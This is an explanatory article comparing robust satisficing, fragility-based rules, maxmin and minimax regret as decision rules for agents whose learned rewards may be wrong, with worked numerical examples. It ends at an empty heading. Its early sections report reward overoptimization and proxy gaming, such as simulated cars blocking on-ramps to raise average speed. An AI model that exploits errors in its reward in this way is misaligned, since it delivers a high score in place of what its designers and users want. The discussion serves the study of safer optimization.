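# Robust satisficing versus pessimistic maximizing for agents with uncertain objectives

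## What goes wrong when an agent maximizes a reward it has learned?

Robust satisficing and pessimistic maximizing are two ways to choose an action when the measure of success may be wrong. A robust satisficer looks for an option that stays good enough even if the measure is far off. A pessimistic maximizer lowers each option's score to allow for possible errors, then picks the option with the highest remaining score. Economists, engineers and conservation biologists have all used rules of this kind. The same problem arises in machine learning, where developers train AI systems to maximize a reward that is only an estimate of what they want.

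The true reward is what the designer or user wants. The agent cannot observe it directly, so it optimizes a proxy reward that developers write by hand or fit to data. The result is a policy, a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action or give each response.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers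 score higher.

The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, people prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Equal rewards give an even split, a one-point gap gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would fit the data equally well. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and any rule that relies on a threshold, such as "at least 5", is meaningless until someone sets a baseline.

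The fine-tuned model from the first step is the reference policy. It produced the answers that people compared, and the agent starts from it. Optimization pressure is how far the agent then moves from the reference policy in pursuit of a higher proxy reward. Developers commonly limit this by subtracting a penalty for the distance.

Two measures of that distance are common. Both use the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one. Both are zero when the policies match, but they treat rare behaviour differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that as the logarithm of the ratio rises, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty grows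 exponentially. A response that has become 1,000 times likelier counts for 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

### Why the errors sit far from the data

A reward model trained this way can be accurate on its own data and still lead to a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable policy. It can happen because training error is an average over the training data. If harmful answers in one odd style make up a thousandth of the examples, the reward model can be wrong about every one of them by the reward's full range and add only 0.001 of that range to its average error. A policy trained against that model may then give only answers in that style. Lukas, in an online summary of the same work, also titled *The perils of optimizing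 learned reward functions*, gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests from training data with hardly any harmful answers that have a cat emoji in place of every space.

More training helps in principle. If the data give every possible action some probability, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But the error that the guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action in the data, so it is tiny for a language model, which has an astronomical number of possible answers. A penalty for leaving the reference policy does not remove the problem either. This worst-case analysis shows that a disastrous reward model could fit the data, but it does not show how often training would produce one. Lukas concedes that deep learning tends to do better than the worst case.

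Laidlaw and colleagues study the same weakness from the designer's side. People pick a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind, so Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward, here written ρ, is positive over the behaviour of the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up but the drivers stuck on the ramps never got to work. In all five test environments, which ranged from a pandemic simulator to a language model, optimizing the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below that of the reference policy. In a diabetes care simulator whose proxy overweighted the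 price of insulin, the true reward fell from about −73,000 to −599,000.

An agent that maximizes a learned reward can go wrong without intending to cheat. It compares many options and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the true reward plus an error, so many of the top-scoring options are there because their errors are large and favourable. A wider search finds more of these options, and the errors are largest where the data was sparse.

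### The overoptimization experiments

Researchers had noticed the effect for years before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The obstacle had been the cost of human judgements, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, whose scores defined the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

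The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and they ran it without the KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled out and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

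Simple formulas fit the gold curves well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. Then

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a gives the early gain and b the rate at which errors eat it up. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. To take made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25 would put the best-of-n peak at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 answers. By d = 4 the whole gain would be gone.

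Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

A riddle from the experiment gives the flavour: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the winner was a pothole, and the gold model liked that one. The clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

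Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, so KL can measure optimization pressure within one method but is poorly suited to comparing it between methods.

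Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy then partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises less than the proxy, but it never falls. If noise and true reward vary equally, half of every gain in the proxy is real. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why the curve turns down instead of flattening. They mainly suspect that the proxy stops tracking the true reward outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model will keep rewarding length after readers have had enough. On this account, most of the damage comes from errors that grow with distance from the data, and a rule that treated every estimate as equally doubtful would not account for that growth.

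The gold model was also a learned model. Human judges can prefer an answer that merely looks right, and the experiment did not account for this second gap, between label and intention.

In their statistical review, Liu and colleagues frame the problem as making decisions with a misspecified model. On this view, the error that matters is the one on the answer the optimizer selects, and a reward model that is accurate on average may badly overrate that answer.

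Later work has mostly borne out the 2022 picture. Some newer methods train the policy on the comparisons directly and skip the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them as well, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

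√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use up. Once M is the limit, further optimization buys nothing and risks overoptimization. Data help very slowly: to double the gain, M has to go to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. With their smallest proxy this form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowness.

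*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy over outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because doing great harm takes skill, and an agent whose capabilities are limited by the right amount does valuable work. The proof depends heavily on the condition that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal leaves the world far worse off than an agent that acts at random. This is plausible for an agent in charge of a power grid, but much less so for one that answers riddles.

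### Risk, severe uncertainty and "good enough"

Decision theorists distinguish risk from severe uncertainty. Under risk, an agent knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur, as in roulette. Under severe uncertainty, it does not know the probabilities either.

Developers can roughly measure a learned reward's error rate close to the reference policy by holding out some comparisons and counting how often the reward model gets them wrong. Far from the reference policy, they have no comparisons to check. They can extrapolate, but only by trusting a model that may not hold there.

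*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the social scientist Herbert Simon, took issue with the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can compute the best choice. Simon's alternative, satisficing, is to search until some option meets an aspiration level and then stop. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a price fixed in advance. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research on the idea and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. That is encouraging for an agent whose learned reward may be wrong. But an agent that stops at the first high enough proxy score may still have chosen an overrated option, so it also needs to account for error in the proxy.

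Three rules supply one:

- **Robust satisficing**, from a method called info-gap decision theory, picks the option that still meets a threshold R_c under the largest error.
- **Maxmin** picks the option whose worst result, over all the reward functions treated as possible, is best.
- **Entropic-risk maximization** picks the option with the highest average reward after marking that average down for uncertainty, by an amount that a risk parameter β controls.

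### Three policies

We can compare them with a small example in which an agent has three candidate policies. For each policy, the agent has an estimated reward (the nominal estimate) and an error scale that expresses how far off the estimate might be. The true reward may fall short of the estimate by up to h times the error scale, where h, the horizon of uncertainty, sets how large an error the agent allows for.

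| Policy | Estimated reward | Error scale | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | h |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2h |
| C | 12 | 6 | 6h |

Policy C has the largest error scale because it is furthest from the data. At h = 1, the shortfall can reach 1 point for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. The table doesn't give the probability of a shortfall of any particular size, so this is a case of severe uncertainty.

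A plain maximizer reads only the column of estimates, and picks C.

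## How does info-gap robust satisficing choose?

A robust satisficer also uses the column of error scales, along with a number that isn't in the table, the lowest reward that would be good enough. This rule comes from Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion, whose info-gap decision theory began in engineering and has spread to economics, conservation and project management. In *Info-Gap Economics* (2008), Ben-Haim defines an info-gap as the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision.

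### The three ingredients

An info-gap analysis starts with a formula R(q, u) for the reward of option q when an uncertain quantity has the value u. This quantity can be a number, a list of numbers or a function, so u could be the true reward function.

The analysis then needs a family of sets U(h), each containing the values of u that are possible at horizon of uncertainty h. At h = 0 the set contains only the nominal estimate, and as h grows, each set contains all the smaller ones. The family usually has no largest set, so the analyst doesn't have to specify a worst case. This is one of Ben-Haim's reasons for denying that the rule is just maxmin under another name. The agent is therefore unsure both which value in a given set is the true one and how large a set to consider.

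The sets carry no probabilities. Ben-Haim (2010) rejects treating all the values in a set as equally likely, since a uniform distribution would add a definite claim about likelihoods that an info-gap model doesn't include.

Finally, the decision maker chooses the threshold R_c based on their needs, not the data. A firm might use its break-even point. For a learned reward, R_c = 3 has to mean 3 points above some baseline, such as the average reward of the reference policy.

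### Robustness

The robustness of an option is the largest h at which the worst reward in the set still meets the threshold:

robustness(q, R_c) = max { h : R(q, u) ≥ R_c for every u in U(h) }.

For each option, the agent widens the set until the worst case only just meets the threshold. The value of h at that point is the option's robustness. If an option misses the threshold even at h = 0, its robustness is zero by convention. The robust satisficer picks the option with the greatest robustness.

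Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) begin with a beam supported at both ends. If the beam is L metres long and carries φ newtons per metre, its greatest bending moment is φL²/8. If the true load can differ from this estimate by up to h newtons per metre anywhere along the beam, the greatest bending moment in the worst case is (φ + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to M, the moment at which the beam fails, and solving for h gives a robustness of 8M/L² − φ. With made-up numbers, a 4-metre beam with an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a breaking moment of 3,000 newton-metres has a robustness of 500 newtons per metre. The engineer can tell the client that the beam will hold as long as the true load is no more than 50% above the estimate, but cannot tell from this calculation whether the load might be heavier than that.

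For the three policies, the worst reward falls in a straight line as h grows, so the definition reduces to

robustness = (estimated reward − R_c) / error scale.

Suppose that R_c = 3. Policy A has 1 point to spare and an error scale of 1, so its robustness is 1. B has 4 points to spare and an error scale of 2, so its robustness is 2. C, which the plain maximizer would pick, has 9 points to spare, but its error scale is 6, so its robustness is only 1.5. The robust satisficer picks B, which would still deliver 3 points if its estimate were too high by twice its error scale.

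Other thresholds give other answers.

| Threshold R_c | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| 6 | 0 (misses the threshold) | 0.5 | 1 | C |

If R_c is 12 or more, all three policies have zero robustness, so the agent cannot use the rule to choose between them. The agent has to lower R_c or look for a fourth policy.

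Now suppose that the agent requires from each policy exactly what the estimate predicts: 4 from A, 7 from B and 12 from C. Each policy then has zero robustness, because the slightest error in the wrong direction would make it miss the requirement. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing, and sometimes puts it more strongly by saying that optimizing has zero robustness. This is true only when the agent requires the full predicted reward. C has zero robustness for getting 12 points, but a robustness of 1.5 for getting 3, which is higher than A's.

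Robustness rises as the agent lowers its threshold, since a lower threshold leaves more room for error. To gain one more unit of robustness, the agent must lower the threshold by an amount that depends on the error scale: 1 point with A, 2 points with B and 6 points with C.

### When robustness curves cross

Plotting an option's robustness against the threshold gives its robustness curve. For each of the three policies the curve is a straight line that slopes down to zero at the estimated reward. The lines for A and B cross at R_c = 1, where both have a robustness of 3, and the lines for B and C cross at R_c = 4.5, where both have 1.25. So A is the most robust choice for thresholds below 1, B between 1 and 4.5, and C from there up to 12. (A and C also cross, at 2.4, but B beats both of them there.)

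Ben-Haim proves that, when errors grow linearly like this, two robustness curves cross exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. An option with both the better estimate and the smaller error scale would be the obvious choice, because it would be more robust at every threshold that either option could meet.

When robustness curves cross, two people with the same estimates and the same uncertainty can rightly choose differently because they need different things. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020) give a foraging example from joint work with Yohay Carmel. An animal can stay where it is or spend a known amount of energy moving to a richer patch. Suppose staying should yield 100 units of energy, while moving should yield 150 but use 40, for a net gain of 110. Either yield might be wrong by some unknown percentage. An optimizer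 moves. But if the animal needs only 50 units to survive, staying is safe up to a 50% shortfall in the yield and moving only up to 40%, because the journey uses 40 units however little food the animal finds. The curves cross at 80 units, so an animal that needs more than that should move, because moving then tolerates a larger shortfall than staying.

The last case matters for an agent with a learned reward because a robust satisficer's caution comes from a modest threshold. A demanding threshold pushes it towards the boldest option, and with R_c just below 12 it chooses the same option as a plain maximizer.

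The choice also switches abruptly at a crossing. With R_c = 4.4 the agent picks B, and with R_c = 4.6 it picks C, the policy furthest from the data. B and C are almost equally robust near the crossing, so the choice between them matters little by the rule's standard, but their worst rewards differ more at larger h. At h = 2 the worst reward is 3 for B and 0 for C, and at h = 4 it is −1 for B and −12 for C. This difference probably matters to a designer who is unsure whether "good enough" means 4.4 or 4.6.

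### Does greater robustness mean better odds?

Under some conditions, robustness ranks options in the same order as their probability of meeting the threshold, even though robustness is not itself a probability. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2016), Ben-Haim calls such results proxy theorems. One applies when the errors, divided by each option's error scale, all follow the same distribution. The most robust option is then also the most likely to meet the threshold, and the agent does not need to know the distribution.

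Suppose the scaled errors of all three policies follow a standard normal distribution. At R_c = 3, the chance of success is 84% for A, 98% for B and 93% for C, which ranks them in the same order as their robustness. A different bell curve, or a skewed one, would change the percentages but could not put A ahead of B.

The condition is strict, and Ben-Haim notes that without such conditions, greater robustness need not raise the probability of success. The condition seems unlikely to hold for a learned reward. Optimization favours overrated options, so the reward estimate for a policy like C is probably more prone to be too high than the estimate for a policy close to the data.

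### Opportuneness

Errors in the estimate can also be favourable. Info-gap theory has a second function for this, opportuneness, which is the smallest h at which a hoped-for windfall becomes possible. A smaller value is better, because the estimate then has to be only slightly too low for the windfall to happen.

Suppose each policy's reward can exceed its estimate by as much as it can fall short, and the windfall is set at 15 points. To reach the windfall, A would need an error of 11 times its error scale, B an error of 4 times its scale, and C an error of only half its scale. C is therefore the most opportune policy, while B is the most robust at R_c = 3. A larger error scale makes a policy less robust but more opportune.

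Ben-Haim expects designers to rely mainly on robustness, since they are usually and rightly averse to risk. They have a further reason to do so when the agent optimizes a learned reward, because a preference for opportuneness would draw the agent to the policies whose rewards are most uncertain.

### Minimizing fragility

Info-gap robustness measures how large an error can get before the reward drops below the threshold, but not how far the reward drops after that. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) develops a version for operations research that accounts for this further drop.

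Their decision maker has a probability distribution estimated from data and knows that the true distribution may differ from it. The decision maker sets a target for the expected reward and looks for the option with the smallest number κ such that, for every possible distribution,

target − expected reward ≤ κ × distance from the estimated distribution.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022) use this form for rewards in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*. The fragility, κ, is the most that the reward can fall below the target per unit of error. Distance here means the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The inequality implies that if there is a 5% chance that the true distribution lies further than r from the estimated one, there is at most a 5% chance that the expected reward falls short of the target by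 more than κr.

If an option misses the target on the estimated distribution, its shortfall is above zero at a distance of zero, so no κ is large enough. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2022), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, therefore require a target no more ambitious than the best result on the estimated distribution. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) applies the same idea to combining several machine-learning models when the mix of cases may change after training. Its method picks the weights with the lowest fragility and assigns infinite fragility to weights that miss the target on the reference mix.

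The info-gap rule and the fragility rule appear side by side in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025). In this work an agent picks an action x, and an adversary then shifts it by an unknown amount δ. Writing f for the reward and R_c for the threshold, the two definitions are:

- **RS-1** picks the action with the smallest fragility, which is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that f(x + δ) ≥ R_c − k × (size of the shift) for every possible shift.
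- **RS-2** picks the action with the largest critical radius, which is the largest distance such that f(x + δ) ≥ R_c for every shift within that distance.

The adversary disturbs the action here, whereas for the three policies the doubt is about the reward. The definitions carry over if h replaces the size of the shift. RS-2 then becomes the info-gap rule, because the critical radius is the largest error at which the threshold still holds. RS-1 becomes the fragility rule. For a policy whose estimate meets the threshold, it requires the smallest k such that

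estimated reward − (error scale × h) ≥ R_c − k × h for every h ≥ 0.

As h grows without limit, the fixed terms become negligible, so k must be at least as large as the error scale. The fragilities of A, B and C are therefore 1, 2 and 6, except that any policy that misses the threshold has infinite fragility.

| Threshold R_c | Fragility of A | Fragility of B | Fragility of C | RS-1 picks | RS-2 picks |
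|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | A | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | A | B |
| 6 | infinite | 2 | 6 | B | C |

In RS-2, every point above the threshold adds to a policy's robustness. In RS-1, with errors of any size allowed, the threshold only determines which policies are eligible, and the rule chooses the one with the smallest error scale. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off that relaxing the target can reduce fragility. In the example, the lowest available fragility falls in steps as the threshold drops, from 6 for thresholds between 7 and 12, to 2 between 4 and 7, and to 1 at 4 or below.

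### Beyond the critical radius

At R_c = 3, RS-2 picks B, whose critical radius is 2. The agent is guaranteed at least 3 points for any error up to h = 2, but RS-2 guarantees nothing for larger errors. RS-1 picks A and guarantees at least 3 − h points. This guarantee is weaker for small errors, but it holds for every h.

At h = 2, the worst-case reward is 3 for B and 2 for A, so B is better. The two are equal at h = 3, and at h = 5 the worst case is −3 for B and −1 for A. The gap is wider at R_c = 6, where RS-2 picks C, which guarantees 6 points at h = 1 but can fall to −12 at h = 4. RS-1 picks B, which can fall only to −1 at h = 4.

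RS-1 is more cautious because it allows for arbitrarily large errors, which is sometimes a mistake. If it were known that no error could exceed H times the error scale, an option's fragility would be its error scale minus (estimated reward − R_c)/H, or zero if that is negative. With R_c = 3, A and B are equally fragile at H = 3. At smaller values of H, RS-1 chooses B, as RS-2 does. When H is 2 or less, B has zero fragility because it can never miss the threshold.

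Saday and colleagues connect the two rules with a third, RS-G, which raises the allowance k × (size of the shift) to a power p. At p = 1 this is RS-1. When p is very large, the allowance is almost zero for shifts smaller than 1/k and enormous for larger ones. The guarantee therefore stays flat and then collapses, as it does in RS-2, and the smallest k gives the largest radius.

For policies whose worst reward falls in a straight line, RS-G ranks them by

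error scale / (estimated reward − R_c)^(1 − 1/p),

with the lowest value best. At p = 1 the margin above the threshold drops out, and as p grows the expression approaches one divided by the info-gap robustness. At R_c = 3, A and B tie at exactly p = 2. A designer who cares more about large errors should go below that and get A, and one who cares more about small errors should go above it and get B.

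### Where the error scales come from

Multiplying every error scale by the same number changes all the robustness values but not their order, so the agent only needs to know the scales' relative sizes. Those sizes do affect the choice, because if C's error scale were 4 instead of 6, its robustness at R_c = 3 would be 2.25, and C would beat B.

Sometimes the error scales follow from the structure of the reward. Ben-Haim treats the case in which the outcome is a weighted sum with uncertain weights. For example, a policy might score 3 on one feature and 4 on another, where each feature's weight in the true reward may be off by up to h. If both errors can reach h at once, the reward can fall short by 3h + 4h, so the error scale is 7. If the analyst instead requires the squared errors to add up to no more than h², the error scale is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In both versions the error scale grows with the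 feature scores, so an agent that pushes a feature to an extreme in pursuit of reward makes its own reward estimate less reliable. The robustness calculation accounts for this effect, but not for features that the designer left out.

With a black-box predictor there may be no such structure. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, measure the scale from data instead. They compare the predictor's forecasts with known outcomes on held-back examples, score the errors, and define fragility as the worst shortfall per unit of that score. The method, conformal calibration, works with any predictor and has statistical guarantees, but these assume that new cases resemble the held-back ones. That is reasonable for a grocer forecasting next week's demand, one of their test cases, but a learned reward meets the assumption only near the reference policy.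 C is far from the data, so the 6 in its row would be a guess.

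## How does maxmin choose?

Maxmin needs no threshold. The agent decides in advance how large an error to allow for, works out the worst reward that each option could then bring, and picks the option whose worst reward is highest. If U is the uncertainty set, the collection of reward functions or probability distributions that the agent treats as possible, it solves

max over options q of [ min over u in U of R(q, u) ].

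The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule between 1939 and 1950 for people who have to act on sample data without a prior, which is the set of probabilities a Bayesian assigns to the possible states of the world before seeing the data. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski sets out the procedure. The decision maker lists the possible states, discards any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and then chooses among the rest by some criterion. Manski holds that there is no optimal criterion for this last step, only reasonable ones.

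For the three policies, the uncertainty set at h contains every true reward from the estimate down to h error scales below it.

| Horizon h | Worst reward of A | Worst reward of B | Worst reward of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −12 | A |

C has the best worst case up to h = 1.25, B from there to h = 3, and A beyond that. The estimates and error scales are the same in every row, so the choice depends entirely on h. The user has to supply h, which requires knowing how wrong the estimates could be. Robust satisficing instead requires knowing how much reward is enough, which a designer can often work out from the task.

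### Where the rule comes from

Wald offered maxmin as a sensible response to ignorance. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from assumptions about preferences.

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg motivates maxmin. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in an unknown mix. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, and they win $100 if they are right. They typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because if black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, red must have more than a 50% chance.

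A set of probabilities can explain it. Suppose someone thinks that black could make up anything from 40% to 60% of urn B. In the worst case a bet on black has an expected payoff of $40, and so does a bet on red, while either bet on urn A is worth $50. In general, maxmin expected utility gives an option f the value

min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P,

where C is the set of probability distributions that the person considers possible (not to be confused with policy C).

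The caution comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom. If someone is indifferent between two options, the axiom requires a random mixture of them to be at least as good as either. Suppose the person tosses a coin and bets on black from urn B if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. This hedge wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so it is worth $50, more than either bet alone. A second axiom, certainty-independence, requires a preference between two options to survive when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. Standard expected utility theory requires this for a mixture with any third option, which would rule out any preference for hedging.

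Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies these two axioms, along with three routine ones, exactly when they choose by maxmin over some set of distributions. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, only one closed, convex set fits their preferences. This answers the objection that maxmin is arbitrary, but it doesn't help much with choosing h, because the theorem derives the set from existing preferences and the designer of an agent has to pick the set first.

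### Too wide or too narrow

If the set is too narrow, the agent overestimates the points it is guaranteed. At h = 1 it picks C and expects at least 6 points, but C may deliver 0 points if the errors can reach h = 2, and −12 if they can reach h = 4. If the set is too wide, the agent is too cautious. At h = 4 it picks A for a guarantee of 3 points, even though C would guarantee 6 if the errors never exceed h = 1.

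If the set of possible reward functions includes ones that give every unfamiliar answer the lowest possible score, a maxmin agent will stick to what it has seen. A set this wide is tempting when the reward is learned, because people's comparisons provide almost no evidence about unfamiliar answers. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the maxmin criterion "intentionally ultra-conservative".

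The statistician Leonard Savage made a sharper complaint in 1951. Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and pointed out that it can lead people to ignore evidence altogether. Manski shows how this happens in a medical trial. Doctors know that an old treatment works with probability a, and they test a new one whose success probability b is unknown. Before the trial they choose a plan that says which results would make them switch. The expected success rate of a plan is

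a + (b − a) × (probability that the plan leads them to switch).

A plan that never switches guarantees a. Any plan that sometimes switches will sometimes do so when b is below a, through bad luck, so its worst case is lower than a. The maxmin doctor therefore keeps the old treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maxmin typically leads to such "no-data rules", which preserve the status quo. For an agent with a learned reward, the status quo would be the reference policy.

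The result depends on judging whole plans before any data arrive. An agent can avoid it by first using the data to shrink the set and then looking for the best worst case.

### Building a better set

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews how researchers have built uncertainty sets since the 1970s. Early sets put simple linear bounds on each unknown probability, which often made policies far too conservative. Later work added structure, for example by fixing the average of an unknown quantity or by admitting only distributions within a certain distance of the estimate. For a learned reward, one could admit only reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is at least ρ on the reference policy's behaviour.

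Structure helps by ruling out implausible combinations of errors. Suppose policy C's error scale of 6 comes from six features of its behaviour, each of which the proxy may overrate by up to h. If the designer has reason to believe that at most two are overrated, the shortfall is at most 2h instead of 6h. At h = 2, C then guarantees 8 points instead of 0, and the agent picks C over B.

Designers can also use data to calibrate the set, keeping only the models under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. As data accumulate and rule out more models, the set shrinks and the agent becomes justifiably bolder. But as with conformal calibration, this helps little with a policy like C, which is far from the data.

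### Minimax regret

Savage proposed that the agent compare regrets instead. An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best option in that state, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose an agent can either hand a question to a person or answer it alone.

| Option | Reward if the proxy is right | Reward if the proxy is wrong | Worst reward | Largest regret |
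|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Answer alone | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maxmin hands over, because 2 is better than 1. Minimax regret answers alone, because that can cost at most 1 point compared with handing over, while handing over can cost 8. In the medical trial, Manski finds that minimax regret comes close to simply adopting the new treatment if it did better in the trial than the old one. (It isn't immune to Savage's complaint, though. Manski notes that it can also ignore the data when patients differ along a continuous scale and nothing links one patient's response to another's.)

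*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) compares maxmin with minimax regret for any two options when the decision maker knows only a lower and an upper bound for each. Maxmin picks the option with the higher lower bound, and minimax regret picks the one with the higher midpoint. If the agent had only policies B and C at h = 2, B's reward would lie between 3 and 7 and C's between 0 and 12. Maxmin would pick B, while minimax regret would pick C, whose midpoint is 6 against B's 5. If the agent could split its work between the two, minimax regret would give C nine sixteenths of it, which would cut the largest possible regret from 7 with C alone to about 3.9.

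With all three policies available, minimax regret chooses C up to h = 2.5, twice the limit for maxmin. This is only partly an advantage. The other policies have high regret because C's reward could be as high as 12, and that estimate is the one most likely to be inflated.

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an irrelevant option can change which of the existing options minimax regret selects. The three policies show this at h = 4. With only A and B available, the largest regret is 7 for A and 5 for B, so the agent picks B. Adding C raises these figures to 12 and 13, and C's own is 19, so the agent now picks A, although nothing about A or B has changed. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that this isn't a sound reason to dismiss the rule, which never picks a dominated option when its choice is unique. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*,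 uses such reversals to identify when a decision maker perceives ambiguity. Still, the reversals are awkward for an agent that searches through a huge number of policies, since its choice among the familiar ones could depend on how many strange ones it happened to consider.

Regret has one advantage over maxmin when rewards are learned from comparisons. Such rewards have no natural zero, and adding a constant to one function in the set can change the maxmin choice, because that function may then never be the worst case. Regret compares options under the same reward function, so the constant cancels out. A maxmin agent, like a robust satisficer, needs a baseline before it can choose.

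### Sequences of decisions

Most agents make many decisions, each of which affects the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which an action earns a reward and moves the world from one state to another with some probability. In the robust version, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst-case total reward. Ou and Bi point out that ignoring this uncertainty is worse in a series of decisions than in a single one, because an overoptimistic estimate misleads the agent throughout the plan.

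The calculation is manageable if the set is rectangular, which means that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. The agent can then work backwards from the final step and solve a small maxmin problem in each state. But rectangular sets can be very pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to cross ten rooms, and exactly one of them contains an obstacle that delays it by a minute. A rectangular set has to allow for an obstacle in every room, so the robot plans for a delay of ten minutes. Without rectangularity the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

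### Agents that learn the uncertainty set

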